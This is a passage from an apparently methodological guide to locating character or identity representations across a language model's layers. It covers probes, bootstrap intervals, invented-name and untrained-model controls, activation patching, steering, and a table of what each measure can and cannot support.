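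Four identities are too few for this. In about a third of the draws (88 of 256), at most two different characters appear. Every remaining distance is then the same, so no correlation can be computed. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* sets the minimum at six identities for choosing a layer on some and testing it on others. Each half then has three identities and only three distances to correlate, so more than six would be better.

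The location of a peak can vary widely between samples. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer for detecting test recognition ranged over 26 per cent of the network in the median case, or about eight layers of a 32-layer model, and over 83 per cent in the worst case. Stability can also depend on the kind of identity. For groups defined by religion and party, Robbani selected the same attention head from random halves of the groups in 87 of 200 tries. For race and religion, no head was selected more than 22 times.

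When the best layer is unclear, the usual reason is that nearby layers score about the same. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), probes on Qwen3-4B scored highest at layer 23, at 0.726, but the interval of 0.708 to 0.745 overlapped those of most neighbouring layers. Computing the difference between two layers' scores within each bootstrap draw compares them more precisely than checking whether their intervals overlap.

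A probe that scores about equally well at every layer can't show where information is located, however many examples the researcher collects. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared an easy and a harder set of examples in GPT-2 Small and BERT. On the easy set, probes scored close to 1 at every layer. On the harder set, the best layer was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight combinations of model and type of bias, which the paper attributes to cues in individual words. The four-way probe in the worked example has the same problem as the probes on the easy set. The harder test suggested earlier, with new characters and paraphrased descriptions, would be more likely to reveal differences between layers.

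### Invented names and untrained models

Two controls help separate character from wording. The first is a set of invented names, such as "Velo Tarn", with no description attached. Attention can carry these names forward as easily as it carries "Ada", so a probe will probably tell them apart. Their variance at each layer shows how much separation comes just from having different names. The second control randomly assigns the descriptions from the main study to the invented names. If distances in the model still match the ratings, the match comes from the descriptions, not from what the model associates with a famous name. The descriptions still share words, so this doesn't replace the lexical baseline.

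The other control is the same architecture with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. The paper ran 300 film reviews through an untrained BERT and correlated the main components of each layer's activations with whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual significance threshold, as expected without correction for the number of tests. A probe on the same untrained network also did better than chance, because even layers with random weights pass on information about the words.

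The untrained model's curve should be plotted with the trained model's. Jeon and colleagues found one model with a clear early peak, and the version with random weights had the same peak. The comparison should use scale-free measures, since activations may grow differently in an untrained network. Random weights are also a weak control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests more specific controls, such as randomising a single block or using a checkpoint from partway through training.

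### Intervening on layers chosen in advance

The correlations and controls narrow the search to a range of layers, which the researcher should fix before intervening. The researcher should then patch in both directions between pairs of identities that weren't used to choose the range. This should be done at several token positions, because patching only the name at layer 2 of the example would miss the copy at the answer position.

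The researcher should compare the result with that of an unrelated prompt change patched at the same layers and tokens, because the architecture fixes the effect of patching at the ends of the network whatever the prompts contain. If patching the chosen range changes the identity the model answers as, and patching other layers at similar depth doesn't, this is evidence that the model uses identity information in that range. Steering with a vector from the same range would then test whether one fixed change can produce the persona across conversations.

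### What each measure supports

| Measure | What a good result supports | Common false reading |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A linear boundary can separate the identities at this layer and token | The layer computes the identity, or the model uses it |
| Between-identity variance | The identities' mean activations are far apart in absolute terms | The identities are more distinct here than in earlier layers |
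| Variance ratio or silhouette | The identities differ by more than the sampled variation in prompts | The difference concerns character and not wording or topic |
| Profile correlation | Distances between identities resemble those in the outside data | The model relies on this arrangement when it answers |
| Change of direction | The layer adds something that is large relative to the existing persona vector | The layer adds new information, or removes the old |
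| Activation patching | This activation affects the output for these prompts | The identity is stored only here, or a layer without an effect lacks it |
| Steering | Later layers can turn this vector into the persona's behaviour | The model normally writes the persona at this layer |
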